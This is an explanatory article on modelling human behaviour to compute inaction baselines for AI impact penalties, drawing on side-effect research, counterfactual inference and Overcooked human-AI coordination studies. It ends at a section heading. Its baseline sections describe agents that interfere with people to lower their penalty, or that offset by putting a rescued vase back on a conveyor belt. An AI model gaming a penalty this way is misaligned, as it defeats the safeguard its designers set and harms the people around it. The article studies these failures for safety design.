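# Models of Human Behavior for Simulating What People Would Have Done

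## What an impact penalty needs from a model of people

A human model is a function that takes a situation, and sometimes its history, and gives probabilities for what a person will do next. Economists, traffic planners and game designers all use such models. AI safety researchers use them to limit side effects, which are unrequested changes a system makes to its surroundings while pursuing a goal. One proposed remedy is an impact penalty, which grows with the difference between the world as it is and the world as it would have been without the system. If people are part of that world, computing the penalty requires predicting what they would have done without the system.

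Researchers usually set the problem up as a Markov decision process. A state describes the environment at one time step, and an action is what the agent does in that state. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function scores each step. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Repeatedly applying policies and the transition function produces a rollout, a simulated sequence of states and actions.

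### The penalty and its baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent this total at every step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁ ; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, sₜ₊₁ is the state the action leads to, s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state, d measures the distance between the two states, and β is a weight. With a sensible weight, the agent will break eggs to make an omelette but walk around a vase on its shortest path. That weight is hard to find. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest starting with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent completes the task, but they concede that a safe and useful middle range may not exist.

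The distance usually depends on what remains possible. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which averages, over all states, how much harder each state is to reach than it would be from the baseline. An alternative, attainable utility, measures how much the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals has changed.

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. This needs no simulation, but it penalizes the agent for changes the agent didn't cause, including what other people do. The agent can therefore reduce its penalty by stopping those people, which researchers call interference.

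The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached had the agent done nothing since the start. It removes the incentive to interfere but creates an incentive to offset. For example, an agent might earn a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Had the agent done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays whole. The agent therefore does best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

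*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It starts from the previous state and compares the action just taken with doing nothing for that one step. Because some effects are delayed, the agent also has to simulate both cases forward with no further action and compare the results.

None of these has become the standard choice. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) returns to the inaction baseline because some offsetting is good. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) concludes that the field needs a new baseline, and points out that inaction can be dangerous,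 since a car on a highway will probably crash if its driver does nothing.

### Where other people enter

The penalty formula has no symbol for other people. Their behavior sits inside the transition function, and it helps to take it out. Write h for a person's action, π_H for the human model and T for the physics of the environment. The probability of each next state when the agent does nothing is then

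P(s′ | s, nothing) = Σₕ π_H(h | s) · T(s′ | s, nothing, h)

An inaction baseline at step 50 applies π_H fifty times, each time in a state that depends partly on its earlier predictions, so small errors can compound. The stepwise baseline restarts from the real state and applies π_H only once. But if the agent rolls the branches forward to catch delayed effects, it again has to simulate people over many steps.

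What counts as the agent doing nothing also affects what people do. In an early definition of inaction, which Lindner and colleagues discuss, the agent is never deployed, while in later work it is present but idle. They note that an agent's mere presence can change the environment. This seems likely to matter a good deal when people are around, since someone who sees an idle robot beside a thirsty plant may assume that the robot will water it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another variant, a reference value from a 2021 blog post by Kosoy, which is the expected performance of an agent that hands every decision to a person. Estimating that value without running the experiment would take little more than a model of the person's decisions.

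The original experiments scripted π_H. In the grid-based sushi restaurant of Krakovna and colleagues (2018), a conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after every move of the agent, and a hungry human at the end of the belt eats whatever arrives. With the starting-state baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility made the agent take the dish off the belt. With either inaction baseline, the agent left the dish alone and performed almost perfectly. The experiments took the outcomes of doing nothing from what the paper calls "a perfect environment model".

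Turner and colleagues' test worlds included a human who paces back and forth along a row, and a pallet that moves towards a human unless the agent gets in the way. Their planning agents also had perfect models, and looked nine steps ahead. The 2020 paper relaxed the need for a perfect model slightly. Its agents estimated the result of doing nothing from their own experience, and assumed that the state would stay the same wherever they had not yet tried doing nothing. Results on the test worlds were similar to those with an exact baseline. With real people, the same assumption would mean modeling everybody as standing still.

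These experiments provide good evidence about baselines and distance measures but none about human models, because each scripted human does the predicted thing with probability one. In their review of the field, Naiff and Goel stress that a real-world agent would use an imperfect world model to compute both the baseline and the deviation from it, and they found the literature on that problem lacking. The method began with scripts or exact simulators, and a penalty for recommender systems later put a learned user model into the baseline. The stepwise baseline is still in use, for example in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), whose agent also has a theory of mind, a component for modelling others' mental states.

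### The trolley in the corridor

A small example shows why it matters when people's behavior is no longer scripted. A robot gains 6 by parking a trolley in a corridor, where it blocks the way to a plant worth 10. The plant dies if nobody waters it today, and a colleague may or may not have been about to water it. Let the weight β be 1, and let the distance be 10 if the plant lives in the baseline but actually dies.

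If the colleague would have watered the plant with probability 0.9, the expected penalty for parking is 0.9 × 10 = 9. This exceeds the benefit of 6, so the robot should leave the corridor clear. But if its model of the colleague gives a probability of 0.4, the robot calculates a penalty of 4 and parks. Conversely, if the colleague is forgetful and the true probability is 0.4, parking has a net benefit of 2, but a robot whose model gives 0.9 keeps the trolley out of the corridor.

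| True probability of watering | Model's probability | Computed penalty | Robot's choice | True expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | leaves corridor clear | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 4 | parks | −3 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 | parks | +2 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 9 | leaves corridor clear | 0, with a gain of 2 forgone |

The robot parks whenever the model's probability is below 0.6. A large error can therefore be harmless, such as 0.65 in place of 0.95, while a small error across the threshold changes the decision. A designer who distrusts the human model could raise the weight β. At β = 2 the threshold falls to 0.3, and the model that wrongly gives 0.4 no longer leads to a dead plant. But the robot then also does not park for the forgetful colleague, even with a perfect model of her.

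### Forecast, intervention and counterfactual

"What would the colleague have done?" can mean several things, and a model that is good at one may be poor at another.

A forecast predicts what a person will do next in the situation as it is. When the robot sees the colleague holding a watering can, it needs probabilities for what she might do in the next minute. Ordinary records of her behavior are the right data for this.

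An intervention concerns what people would do on average if the agent followed a different policy, such as how often the plant would get watered if the robot always left the corridor clear. Ordinary records can give the wrong answer. Suppose the robot has kept the corridor clear only on busy days, when the colleague is nearly always in the office. The watering rate on the clear days will then be too high for quiet days. Statisticians call this confounding. An experiment can remove it by having the robot leave the corridor clear on randomly chosen days and counting how often the plant gets watered.

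A counterfactual concerns what a particular person would have done on a particular occasion. This morning the trolley was there, and the colleague left without watering the plant. The counterfactual question is whether she would have watered it if the trolley had not been there, and no experiment can rerun the morning to find out. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) describes interventions as forward-looking and counterfactuals as retrospective, because a counterfactual also takes account of what happened.

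The average over mornings like this one is enough for deciding in advance whether to park, and it gave the 9 above. A problem arises when a program compares two simulated branches and draws the colleague's choice separately in the actual branch and in the baseline. Even if the robot stays idle, the branches differ in what happens to the plant with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the distance counts gains as well as losses, the robot then gets an expected penalty of 1.8 for doing nothing. Turner and colleagues avoid this by subtracting expected values, which cancel when the agent is idle.

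But an average can describe an outcome that would never happen. In an appendix to the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not interfere when the person is going to break the vase, and should not break it itself when the person isn't. An average baseline, in which the vase is nine-tenths intact, fits neither case. They would prefer to compare the agent's effects with what would have happened on that particular occasion, by holding the simulator's random seed fixed, but they say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

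Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a weight β times the harm rate from each outcome, where the harm rate is the probability that a patient does worse under the chosen action than under a reference action. In their toy case of four patients and two time steps, surgery at both steps gives the best total outcome, 30, but causes harm in half of the cases, while surgery followed by medication gives 29 and causes harm in a quarter. Their penalty is much like the robot's, except that it compares the chosen action with a reference action instead of inaction. Computing it requires knowing how the same patient's outcomes under the two treatments are related, which averages alone don't show.

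### Inferring chance and using it again

The standard route to a counterfactual comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It treats a person's action as the output of a fixed function with two inputs, the situation and a set of chance factors. The chance factors stand for everything the model cannot see, such as how the colleague slept and whether she was late for a meeting. Pearl's three steps are:

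1. Abduction: infer the chance factors from what happened.
2. Action: change the situation, here by taking the trolley away.
3. Prediction: run the function again with the inferred chance factors.

*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with Alice, who chose one of two job offers and now wonders about the other. From what she has since learned about the two companies, she can infer some of the conditions that held all along. She can use these to judge how the other job would have gone, instead of imagining a company from scratch.

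To carry out the steps for a choice among several options, Oberst and Sontag proposed the Gumbel-max method, which defines how probabilities and random noise determine the choice. For each option i, the method draws a number uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1 and converts it to noise gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ). It then picks the option with the largest value of log pᵢ + gᵢ, where pᵢ is the option's probability, so each option is chosen with probability pᵢ. For a counterfactual, it keeps only noise that would have produced the observed choice, replaces the probabilities with those for the changed situation, and picks the largest value again. The simplest way to find noise that fits the observed choice is to draw it repeatedly and reject every draw that gives a different choice.

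Oberst and Sontag applied this to changes in a patient's condition, but the mechanism comes from the study of human choice, where economists use it to describe people who maximize utility. So it carries over naturally to the colleague. Let the trolley now be a narrow one that she can squeeze past. With the trolley there she waters the plant with probability 0.3, and with the corridor clear with probability 0.9. This morning she skipped it. Two draws of noise that fit the observation:

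| Noise (water, skip) | Scores with trolley (water, skip) | Choice with trolley | Scores with clear corridor (water, skip) | Choice with clear corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5 | −1.00, 0.14 | skip | 0.09, −1.80 | water |
| −0.5, 2.0 | −1.70, 1.64 | skip | −0.61, −0.30 | skip |

On a morning like the one in the top row, she would have watered the plant if the trolley had not been in the corridor. In the bottom row, she was so reluctant to water it that she would not have done so even if the corridor had been clear.

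With only two options, all the noise can be represented by a single number U between 0 and 1, and the calculation can be done by hand. She waters the plant when U is below her probability of watering. She skipped it with the trolley there, so U was above 0.3. She would have watered it in a clear corridor if U was below 0.9. The counterfactual probability is therefore (0.9 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.86. If she had squeezed past the trolley and watered the plant, U would have been below 0.3, and she would certainly have watered it with the corridor clear too.

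Averaging over the two kinds of morning gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.857 = 0.9, which is the interventional probability again. Buesing and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the model is right. The penalty is now correctly assigned, at about 8.6 on mornings when she skips and zero on mornings when she waters the plant anyway. If the trolley blocks the corridor completely, her failure to water gives no information about what she would have done without it, so the probability goes back to 0.9.

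A good experiment can provide the probabilities 0.3 and 0.9, but data cannot show how U links them. Suppose that in a clear corridor she waters the plant whenever U is above 0.1. She would still water it nine times in ten, so no record of her behavior could distinguish this mechanism from the original. But under this mechanism, had the corridor been clear, she would have watered the plant on every morning that she skipped. Here the choice of mechanism changes the probability that she would have watered only from 0.86 to 1. If both probabilities had been one half, it could have changed that probability from 0 to 1, and the penalty from 0 to 10.

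Oberst and Sontag defend their choice with a condition they call counterfactual stability. A different option can replace the observed one only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than the observed option's. With two options, this reduces to monotonicity, an older assumption from epidemiology. In the corridor example, monotonicity means that clearing the way never stops the colleague from watering the plant. This assumption seems a reasonable default for her, but it would be a worse one for someone who waters the plant out of defiance.

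Others have tried to account for the uncertainty. Li and colleagues cannot estimate the correlation between a patient's two possible outcomes from data, so they recommend varying it over a plausible range and checking whether the conclusions hold. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) sets out the Gumbel-max calculation for a whole observed path, with separate noise for every transition. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends it to a range of candidate models and derives upper and lower bounds on the counterfactual probabilities. In every model in the range, keeping the state and action the same gives exactly the same outcome, so an idle robot would incur no penalty.

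Reusing the same chance factors in a counterfactual simulation does not correct a model whose probabilities are wrong. Oberst and Sontag showed this with 1,000 simulated sepsis patients. They hid glucose levels and diabetes from the model, then used the model to derive a treatment policy. The policy was much worse than the one that had produced the data, but in both ordinary and counterfactual simulation it appeared better. For one patient who died, all five counterfactual histories ended in discharge, because the new policy stopped treatment while the hidden glucose level was dangerously low. Buesing and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect counterfactual simulation to beat ordinary simulation when the model's mechanisms are accurate and only the distribution of chance factors is hard to capture. To judge whether any model of people meets that condition, one has to start with how well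 such models predict.

### Four kinds of human model and how to score them

Behavioral cloning imitates people by training a model, with supervised learning, to output the action a person took in each recorded state. A Boltzmann-rational planner assumes that people pursue a reward and choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so worse mistakes are rarer. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each option's reward and choosing the option with the highest total gives the same probabilities. A theory-of-mind network is a neural network that infers an agent's traits, goals or beliefs from its past behavior and uses them to predict its next action. A language-model simulator is a language model prompted or trained to answer or act as a person would.

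The most common score for such models is next-action accuracy, the share of recorded steps at which the model's top prediction matches what the person did. It is easy to understand but can be badly misleading for an impact penalty. Suppose the colleague waters the plant on nine days out of ten. One model gives watering a probability of 0.9 every day, and another gives it 0.55. Watering is the top prediction of both models, so both score 90 percent. But the first model gives a penalty of 9, which stops the robot from parking in the corridor, while the second gives a penalty of 5.5, which does not.

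Cross-entropy does distinguish the two models. It is the average negative log probability that a model gave to the action taken, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, the 0.9 model scores about 0.33 and the 0.55 model about 0.62. Cross-entropy is the more relevant measure because the penalty depends on probabilities, but it is still computed one step at a time, with the model given the real state before each prediction.

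A rollout offers no such correction. In a closed-loop test, the tester feeds the model's predictions back to it over many steps and compares the resulting sequence with real behavior. For the corridor, the tester would simulate a month of mornings, starting each with the plant as the simulated colleague left it the day before, and compare the result with a real month in which the robot stayed idle. The idle month matters because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in. If the model was trained on months when the robot was busy, its data cover how the colleague works around trolleys, but the inaction baseline requires a prediction of what she does when there are none.

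## Overcooked: imitation and self-play as predictions of human partners

The best-known test of behavioral cloning in a shared environment uses the cooking game Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tests whether an AI agent cooperates better with people if it has trained with a model of them. This required building human models, running them for hundreds of steps and comparing their predictions with real players' behavior. Anyone computing an inaction baseline would have to do much the same, although the paper does not study side effects.

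### The kitchen

Overcooked is a video game in which players run a kitchen together. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version for two cooks on a grid. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup they deliver earns both of them 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or interact with whatever is in front of them, for example by taking an onion from a dispenser.

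The researchers designed five layouts and paid pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to play them.

| Layout | What makes it hard | Games kept | Score of a clone playing with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share a small space and easily collide | 16 | Mostly similar to an average human |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for a different job | 17 | Mostly similar to an average human |
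| Coordination Ring | Both cooks have to travel around a narrow loop | 16 | Mostly similar to an average human |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone | 12 | Clearly lower |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them around it | 15 | Clearly lower |

The games were meant to last about 1,200 steps. The researchers dropped those that ended early and those in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could have scored alone, such as 220 points in Cramped Room. The training data therefore excluded the worst cooperators. This is reasonable for building a good partner, but it biases a baseline, because the person whose behavior the agent has to predict may be one of those excluded.

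### Cloning the cooks

For each layout, Carroll and colleagues split the games at random into two groups and trained a separate clone on each. They used one clone to build AI agents and the other, which they call the proxy human, to stand in for a real person in tests. Because the two clones come from different games, an agent can't do well in the test merely by exploiting the quirks of the clone it practiced with.

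Each game gives two records, one per cook, so a layout provides about 36,000 steps of play. This is little data for a neural network, and the researchers made the task easier by describing each state with 64 hand-made features. These include the cook's own position, the direction the cook is facing, any empty counters next to them, and the relative positions of the other player, the serving counter, the dispensers, the closest onion, dish and soup, and the closest pot in each stage of filling and cooking. A small network with two hidden layers, trained to minimize cross-entropy, turns the features into a probability for each of the six actions.

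None of these features records what happened earlier, so a cook who has just bumped into their partner four times gets the same prediction as one who has just arrived at that spot.

The researchers trained five clones on each group of games and picked one from each set by hand so that the proxy human would score slightly higher than the clone used for training. They reasoned that imitators usually do worse than the people they imitate, so this would make the pair more realistic. The researchers therefore partly chose the gap between the two models.

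When the clones played, they sometimes repeated one action endlessly, for example when two of them walked into each other. The researchers added a hand-written rule that makes a clone take a random action if it has been stuck in the same position for three or more steps. As far as they could tell, the rule had no other significant effect on the clones' behavior. But the need for this rule shows that the learned model could not run for long on its own, even in a kitchen where it had trained.

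### Partners that never met a person

Self-play needs no human data. An agent plays with a copy of itself for millions of steps while a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the score. This method has produced programs that beat experts at Go and other competitive games. Using a self-play agent as a model of a human partner assumes that the other cook will do what the agent would do in their place.

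An example from the paper shows why this assumption does more harm in cooperation than in competition. In a competitive game, an agent that plans for its opponent's best reply expects 3 points, and gets 7 if the opponent blunders. In a cooperative game, an agent that counts on its partner's best reply expects 8 points, but both players get 1 if the partner blunders.

Population-based training is meant to make agents less dependent on one partner. Here it used three agents that practiced in every pairing. From time to time, the algorithm replaced the worst agent with a copy of the best and slightly altered the copy's training settings.

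The agent that Carroll and colleagues favored trained with the clone instead. They made the clone part of the environment, so its actions became part of the transition function, as π_H is in the formula for the inaction baseline. Then they used ordinary reinforcement learning to find the policy that scores best in that environment. On most layouts this failed at first, because the agent never learned to cook and left the clone to earn all the points. They got better results by starting with self-play and gradually bringing in the clone. The agent trained with the clone from the beginning only in Forced Coordination, where neither player can score alone.

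### Scores with the proxy human and with people

In simulation, each agent played 400-step games with the proxy human. The agents from self-play and population-based training had scored very well when paired with themselves, but with the proxy human they struggled even to match a plain clone in the same role. The agent trained with a clone did much better, and came closer to the score of an agent trained with the proxy human itself.

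In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people use both. So the agent would wait for its partner to deliver a soup from the top pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually settled on one direction of travel for each part of the job, and kept colliding with partners who went the other way.

In the study with real people, 60 participants each played all five layouts with one kind of agent as a partner. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than both alternatives in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the other two. An analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ by more than chance would explain, found an effect of agent type on score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). The comparison with self-play favored the clone-trained agent (p = .01). In some layouts, people scored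 significantly higher with this agent than pairs of people did.

An agent can be a better partner without predicting people better, though. The clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so practicing with it exposes an agent to more situations, which alone might help. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because population-based training should have had the same benefit and didn't.

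Later evidence makes it more plausible. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten self-play agents separately and then paired them with each other. In Counter Circuit the agents averaged 163 points with themselves and 59 with strangers. The researchers then repeated the training, but started each practice game from a state that had come up between mismatched partners. Scores with strangers rose to 140, although every agent still trained only with itself. In Forced Coordination they rose from 138 to 193, almost as high as with a familiar partner. So unfamiliar states caused a good part of the drop in scores with strangers. The strangers were other AI agents, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure with people has the same cause. But it does mean that higher scores are weak evidence for a human model, and that one should look at the model's predictions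 directly.

### The prediction test

Carroll and colleagues tested how well each model predicted people's actions in the games from their user study. For each step a person took while playing with an AI agent, they looked up the probability that each model assigned to that action. The self-play and population-based agents predicted people poorly, and the two behavior-cloned models did clearly better.

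Cross-entropy becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to something that happens, so the researchers raised every probability below 0.001 to that value, which caps the loss for a single action at 6.9. A uniform guess over the six actions would have a loss of 1.8 at every step. The cap lowered the losses of the self-play and population-based agents the most, because they were most often confident and wrong. Even in their worst mistakes, the clones gave the human's action a probability of roughly 0.01, about ten times the minimum, for a loss of about 4.6.

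Reinforcement learning causes this kind of overconfidence because it pushes a policy towards the action that earns the most reward, even when another is nearly as good and people would sometimes choose each. Adding randomness to a planner's choices can allow for this, and researchers have since tested such a planner on the same players.

The clones had learned from games between two people but were tested on games between a person and an AI agent. It is encouraging for cloning that they predicted tolerably under this modest distribution shift, but according to the paper, the clone predicts real people much less well than it predicts the proxy human. The test also covered only single steps, not rollouts.

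### Planners that got stuck

The closest thing to a test of the clones in rollouts came from a planning agent. It searched ahead through possible sequences of actions instead of learning by trial and error, and used a model of its partner at every step. The computation was feasible on only two layouts.

The planner did well when it had an exact model of the proxy human but far worse when it used the other clone as its model, because it and the proxy human often got stuck in loops that lasted for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. The two clones shared an architecture and were trained on games from the same pool of players, so the mismatch between them was milder than the mismatch between a clone and a real person.

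This happened because the researchers had every player always take its most probable action, to keep the search manageable. Suppose that a clone facing a blocked path assigns a probability of 0.6 to standing still and 0.4 to stepping aside. If the program samples from these probabilities, the chance that the clone stands still for 20 steps is 0.6²⁰, or about 4 in 100,000. If the program always picks the most probable action, the clone stands still forever. Measuring next-action accuracy does not reveal this problem. A simulated baseline should therefore use sampled actions, averaged over many rollouts if the goal is an expected value.

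A different planner assumed that its partner would move as efficiently as possible. It did very well with a copy of itself and badly with the proxy human, largely because people move much more slowly than that. An impact penalty whose baseline made the same assumption would overestimate how many soups people would have had time to make.

### How a small error grows

Sampling prevents endless loops but doesn't correct wrong probabilities. If a clone has a 5 percent chance at each step of departing from what the person would have done, the probability that a rollout of T steps has no departure is 0.95ᵀ, or about 36 percent for 20 steps.

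| Chance of departing at each step | No departure in 20 steps | In 50 steps | In 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 8% | almost never |
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% | 67% |

A full game in the user study lasted 400 steps. A clone would need an error rate of at most about 0.17 percent per step to complete half of these games without a departure.

The damage depends on what happens after a departure. A cloned cook who takes a wrong turn may end up in a state that no recorded cook ever visited, and the training data give no guidance there. In the worst case the clone never finds its way back. Let ε be the chance of a first departure at each step. The probability that the clone has gone astray by step t is at most tε, so the expected number of steps spent astray is at most

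ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2

The time a clone spends astray grows roughly with the square of the episode's length. If the clone errs with a probability ε of 1 percent at each step and never recovers, it spends on average 2 of 20 steps astray, but 7 of 40. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved the classical version of this result. If a clone errs with probability ε in the states that the demonstrator visits, and the penalty for each step is at most 1, then over T steps the clone's total penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε.

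If the clone always recovers within k steps, the expected number of steps astray is at most kεT, which grows only in proportion to T. The three-step rule in Overcooked can be seen as a crude recovery mechanism. It quickly ends one kind of error, but does nothing about a cook who keeps moving in the wrong part of the kitchen.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth is not inevitable. They analyzed clones that learn by minimizing cross-entropy over complete demonstrations, as the Overcooked clones did. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, the clone's expected shortfall is at most a constant times

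R · log N / n

R is the largest total reward possible in one episode, N is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and n is the number of demonstrations. The episode length T does not appear separately because each demonstration is a sample of a whole episode, so enough demonstrations limit the share of episodes in which the clone departs from the demonstrator at all. If every step can earn a reward, R grows with T, and the bound is linear in T instead of quadratic.

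Comparing two clones shows why the choice of error measure matters. Suppose people at a junction in Coordination Ring turn left half the time and right half the time. One clone turns left 55 percent of the time and right 45 percent. The other turns each way 47.5 percent of the time and drops the onion the remaining 5 percent, which no person does there. Both clones misplace 5 percent of the probability. Over 20 such choices, however, 64 percent of the second clone's rollouts contain something no person would do, while all of the first clone's rollouts could have come from a person.

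Cross-entropy distinguishes the two clones. The lopsided clone's loss exceeds the lowest achievable value by 0.005 per step, and the onion-dropper's by 0.051. These excesses add up over a rollout, reaching 0.1 for the lopsided clone after 20 steps. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities of any outcome under the person and the clone then differ by at most √(0.1/2), or 22 percentage points. For the onion-dropper, the true difference can be as large as 64 points. Designers who want trustworthy rollouts should therefore care a good deal about whether a model ever does things that people don't.

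The kitchen clones hardly meet the conditions of the more hopeful analysis. It requires that the learner be able to represent the demonstrator's policy, but the clones had no access to history, which people surely use. When demonstrators vary their behavior, the error can also shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, and n was tiny. If the two groups of games were about equal in size, each clone learned from six to nine games.

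Both bounds also assume that the clone runs in the environment the demonstrations came from. As in the corridor, an inaction baseline breaks this assumption, because the recorded cooks all had a partner who was helping to make soup. In Forced Coordination, a person with an idle partner can't deliver anything, and would presumably notice this eventually and give up or start experimenting. A clone trained on pairs who cooperated has no examples of how people respond to an idle partner, and might well keep passing onions to a partner who never takes them.

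### Cooks who learn, and cooks who won't cook

The clone's policy is also fixed for the whole game, while people change theirs. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population-based agents stuck to one particular route to the serving counter, even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to keep clear. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the agent trained with the clone had a smaller advantage with real people than in simulation because people could adapt to a self-play agent's odd habits, which the proxy human couldn't do.

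McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, observed the process over a longer period. They rebuilt Cramped Room and had people play 20 games in a row, either with another person or with a fixed self-play agent. After excluding inactive participants, they had data from 18 human pairs and 23 people who played with the agent. The human pairs improved steadily. People who played with the agent had flat scores but gradually took over a larger share of the deliveries. They present the study as a demonstration of their software, so the result is suggestive at best.

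If this finding holds up, it creates two problems for a simulated baseline. A model fitted to the early games would get the division of labor wrong in the later ones, and anyone who checked only the team's score would miss the error. The second problem is harder. Without the agent, the same people would have spent those 20 games learning to work alone or with somebody else, and the baseline has to include that learning even though it never took place.

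After inspecting the games in the 2019 study, Carroll and colleagues removed 41 in which the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. They guess that these people, who knew their partner was an AI system, were trying to find out what would break it. With those games included, the agent trained with the clone still did better than the one from population-based training (p < .01), but the evidence that it did better than the self-play agent was weaker (p = .06).

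Either analysis is defensible for deciding who makes the better teammate, but a baseline has to include these people. Their behavior was a response to the AI, so without it they would have behaved differently, and that difference is part of the AI's impact. Predicting the difference requires a model of how they behave without the AI, but the study's records show only how they responded to it.

Carroll and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps and so could represent a person who is learning. They also suggest collecting new games between people and the current agent, retraining the clone on them, and repeating the process, so that the data always cover the situations the agent creates. For an inaction baseline, researchers could similarly have the agent stand idle from time to time and record what people do.

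### The play that clones leave out

Even when people are willing to cook, the clones reproduce only part of their behavior. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, ran the 2019 clones in three of the layouts and compared their games with the original human ones. For each player in each game, they measured the share of the onions that the player put in the pots and the share of the soups that the player delivered. On these measures, the clones' games covered only a narrow part of the human range.

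This test is closed-loop and measures behavior instead of score. A clone can match the average human score, as most of these did in two of the three layouts, without reproducing the cooks who make nearly all the deliveries or those who make hardly any. Pooling data from different people probably contributes to this. If half of the recorded cooks specialize in onions and half in dishes, and the current state doesn't indicate which type the clone is imitating, the clone will mix the two at every step and behave like a generalist.

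Yu and colleagues generated a wider range of partners without using human data. They trained cooks in pairs, in which one cook pursued the ordinary score and the other had a hidden reward with random weights on events such as picking up a dish or placing an onion in a pot. They proved that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it a best response to the partner. Then they trained a final agent to cooperate with a selection of the hidden-reward cooks and some conventional ones.

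In Counter Circuit, the new agent scored about 107 with the 2019 clones as partners, slightly below the best rival's 109 to 111, but it did significantly better than its rivals with real people. Tests with clones had therefore missed a difference that mattered to people. Only about a dozen participants played each layout, but the result fits the narrow range of the clones' games. In a new kitchen that also had tomatoes, a scripted partner who cooked only tomatoes scored 278 with the new agent and between 16 and 23 with its rivals, which kept putting onions in the tomato soup.

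A drawback of random rewards as a baseline is that they produce a list of possible cooks without showing how common each one is. That list is enough for an agent that has to be prepared for any partner. But calculating an expected penalty requires the probability that this particular person would have made tomato soup, which only data about people can provide.

Much later work on partner models shares this limit. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue that cloning is weak because human data is expensive and scarce. They instead trained a generative network to imitate a population of simulated agents. A second network then searches for the imitated partners whose results drop most when they play with the learning agent rather than with copies of themselves. This should find the agent's weak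 points, but it deliberately overrepresents difficult partners, so the resulting mixture doesn't estimate what people do.

In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026) trained a more elaborate clone on the 2019 human data. A language model that can process images first describes what distinguishes one recorded game from another. A second network learns to produce an encoded version of such a description from the last few moments of play, and the clone chooses its actions based on both the description and the current state. The network renews the description at intervals, which gives the clone some memory and lets it keep to one style for a while. This addresses the problem of the generalist cook quite directly.

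In Cramped Room, the new clone and a proxy human together scored 152 points, compared with 116 for a clone without the descriptions. In Asymmetric Advantages, the scores were 228 and 216. The higher scores make the new clone a better teammate, but it may not cook more like a person. In a separate task, in which a robot arm aligns a box, Trivedi and colleagues compared the states that the clones visited with those in the human demonstrations, and the distance fell from 0.70 to 0.05. A simulated baseline would need the same kind of measurement in Overcooked.

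Cloned proxies have become a routine part of testing. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers that use Overcooked to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners. They tested their own agent with both cloned proxies and 73 real participants, and it outperformed its rivals in both tests. This gives some support to using proxies as an easy way to choose between agents. But tests with proxies can identify the best agent even if the proxies don't divide up the work as people do, and Yu and colleagues found that the clones' games showed too narrow a range of ways to divide it.

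## The Boltzmann-rational planner, tested on the same players

A Boltzmann-rational planner predicts what a person will do from what they want, so it needs no recordings of people in the situation it predicts. This is attractive for a baseline, because often nobody has recorded what people do without the AI. Researchers tested such a planner on the Overcooked games that the clones learned from, and it did no better than guessing, largely because people are slow and have habits.

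### Luce's rule and the rationality coefficient

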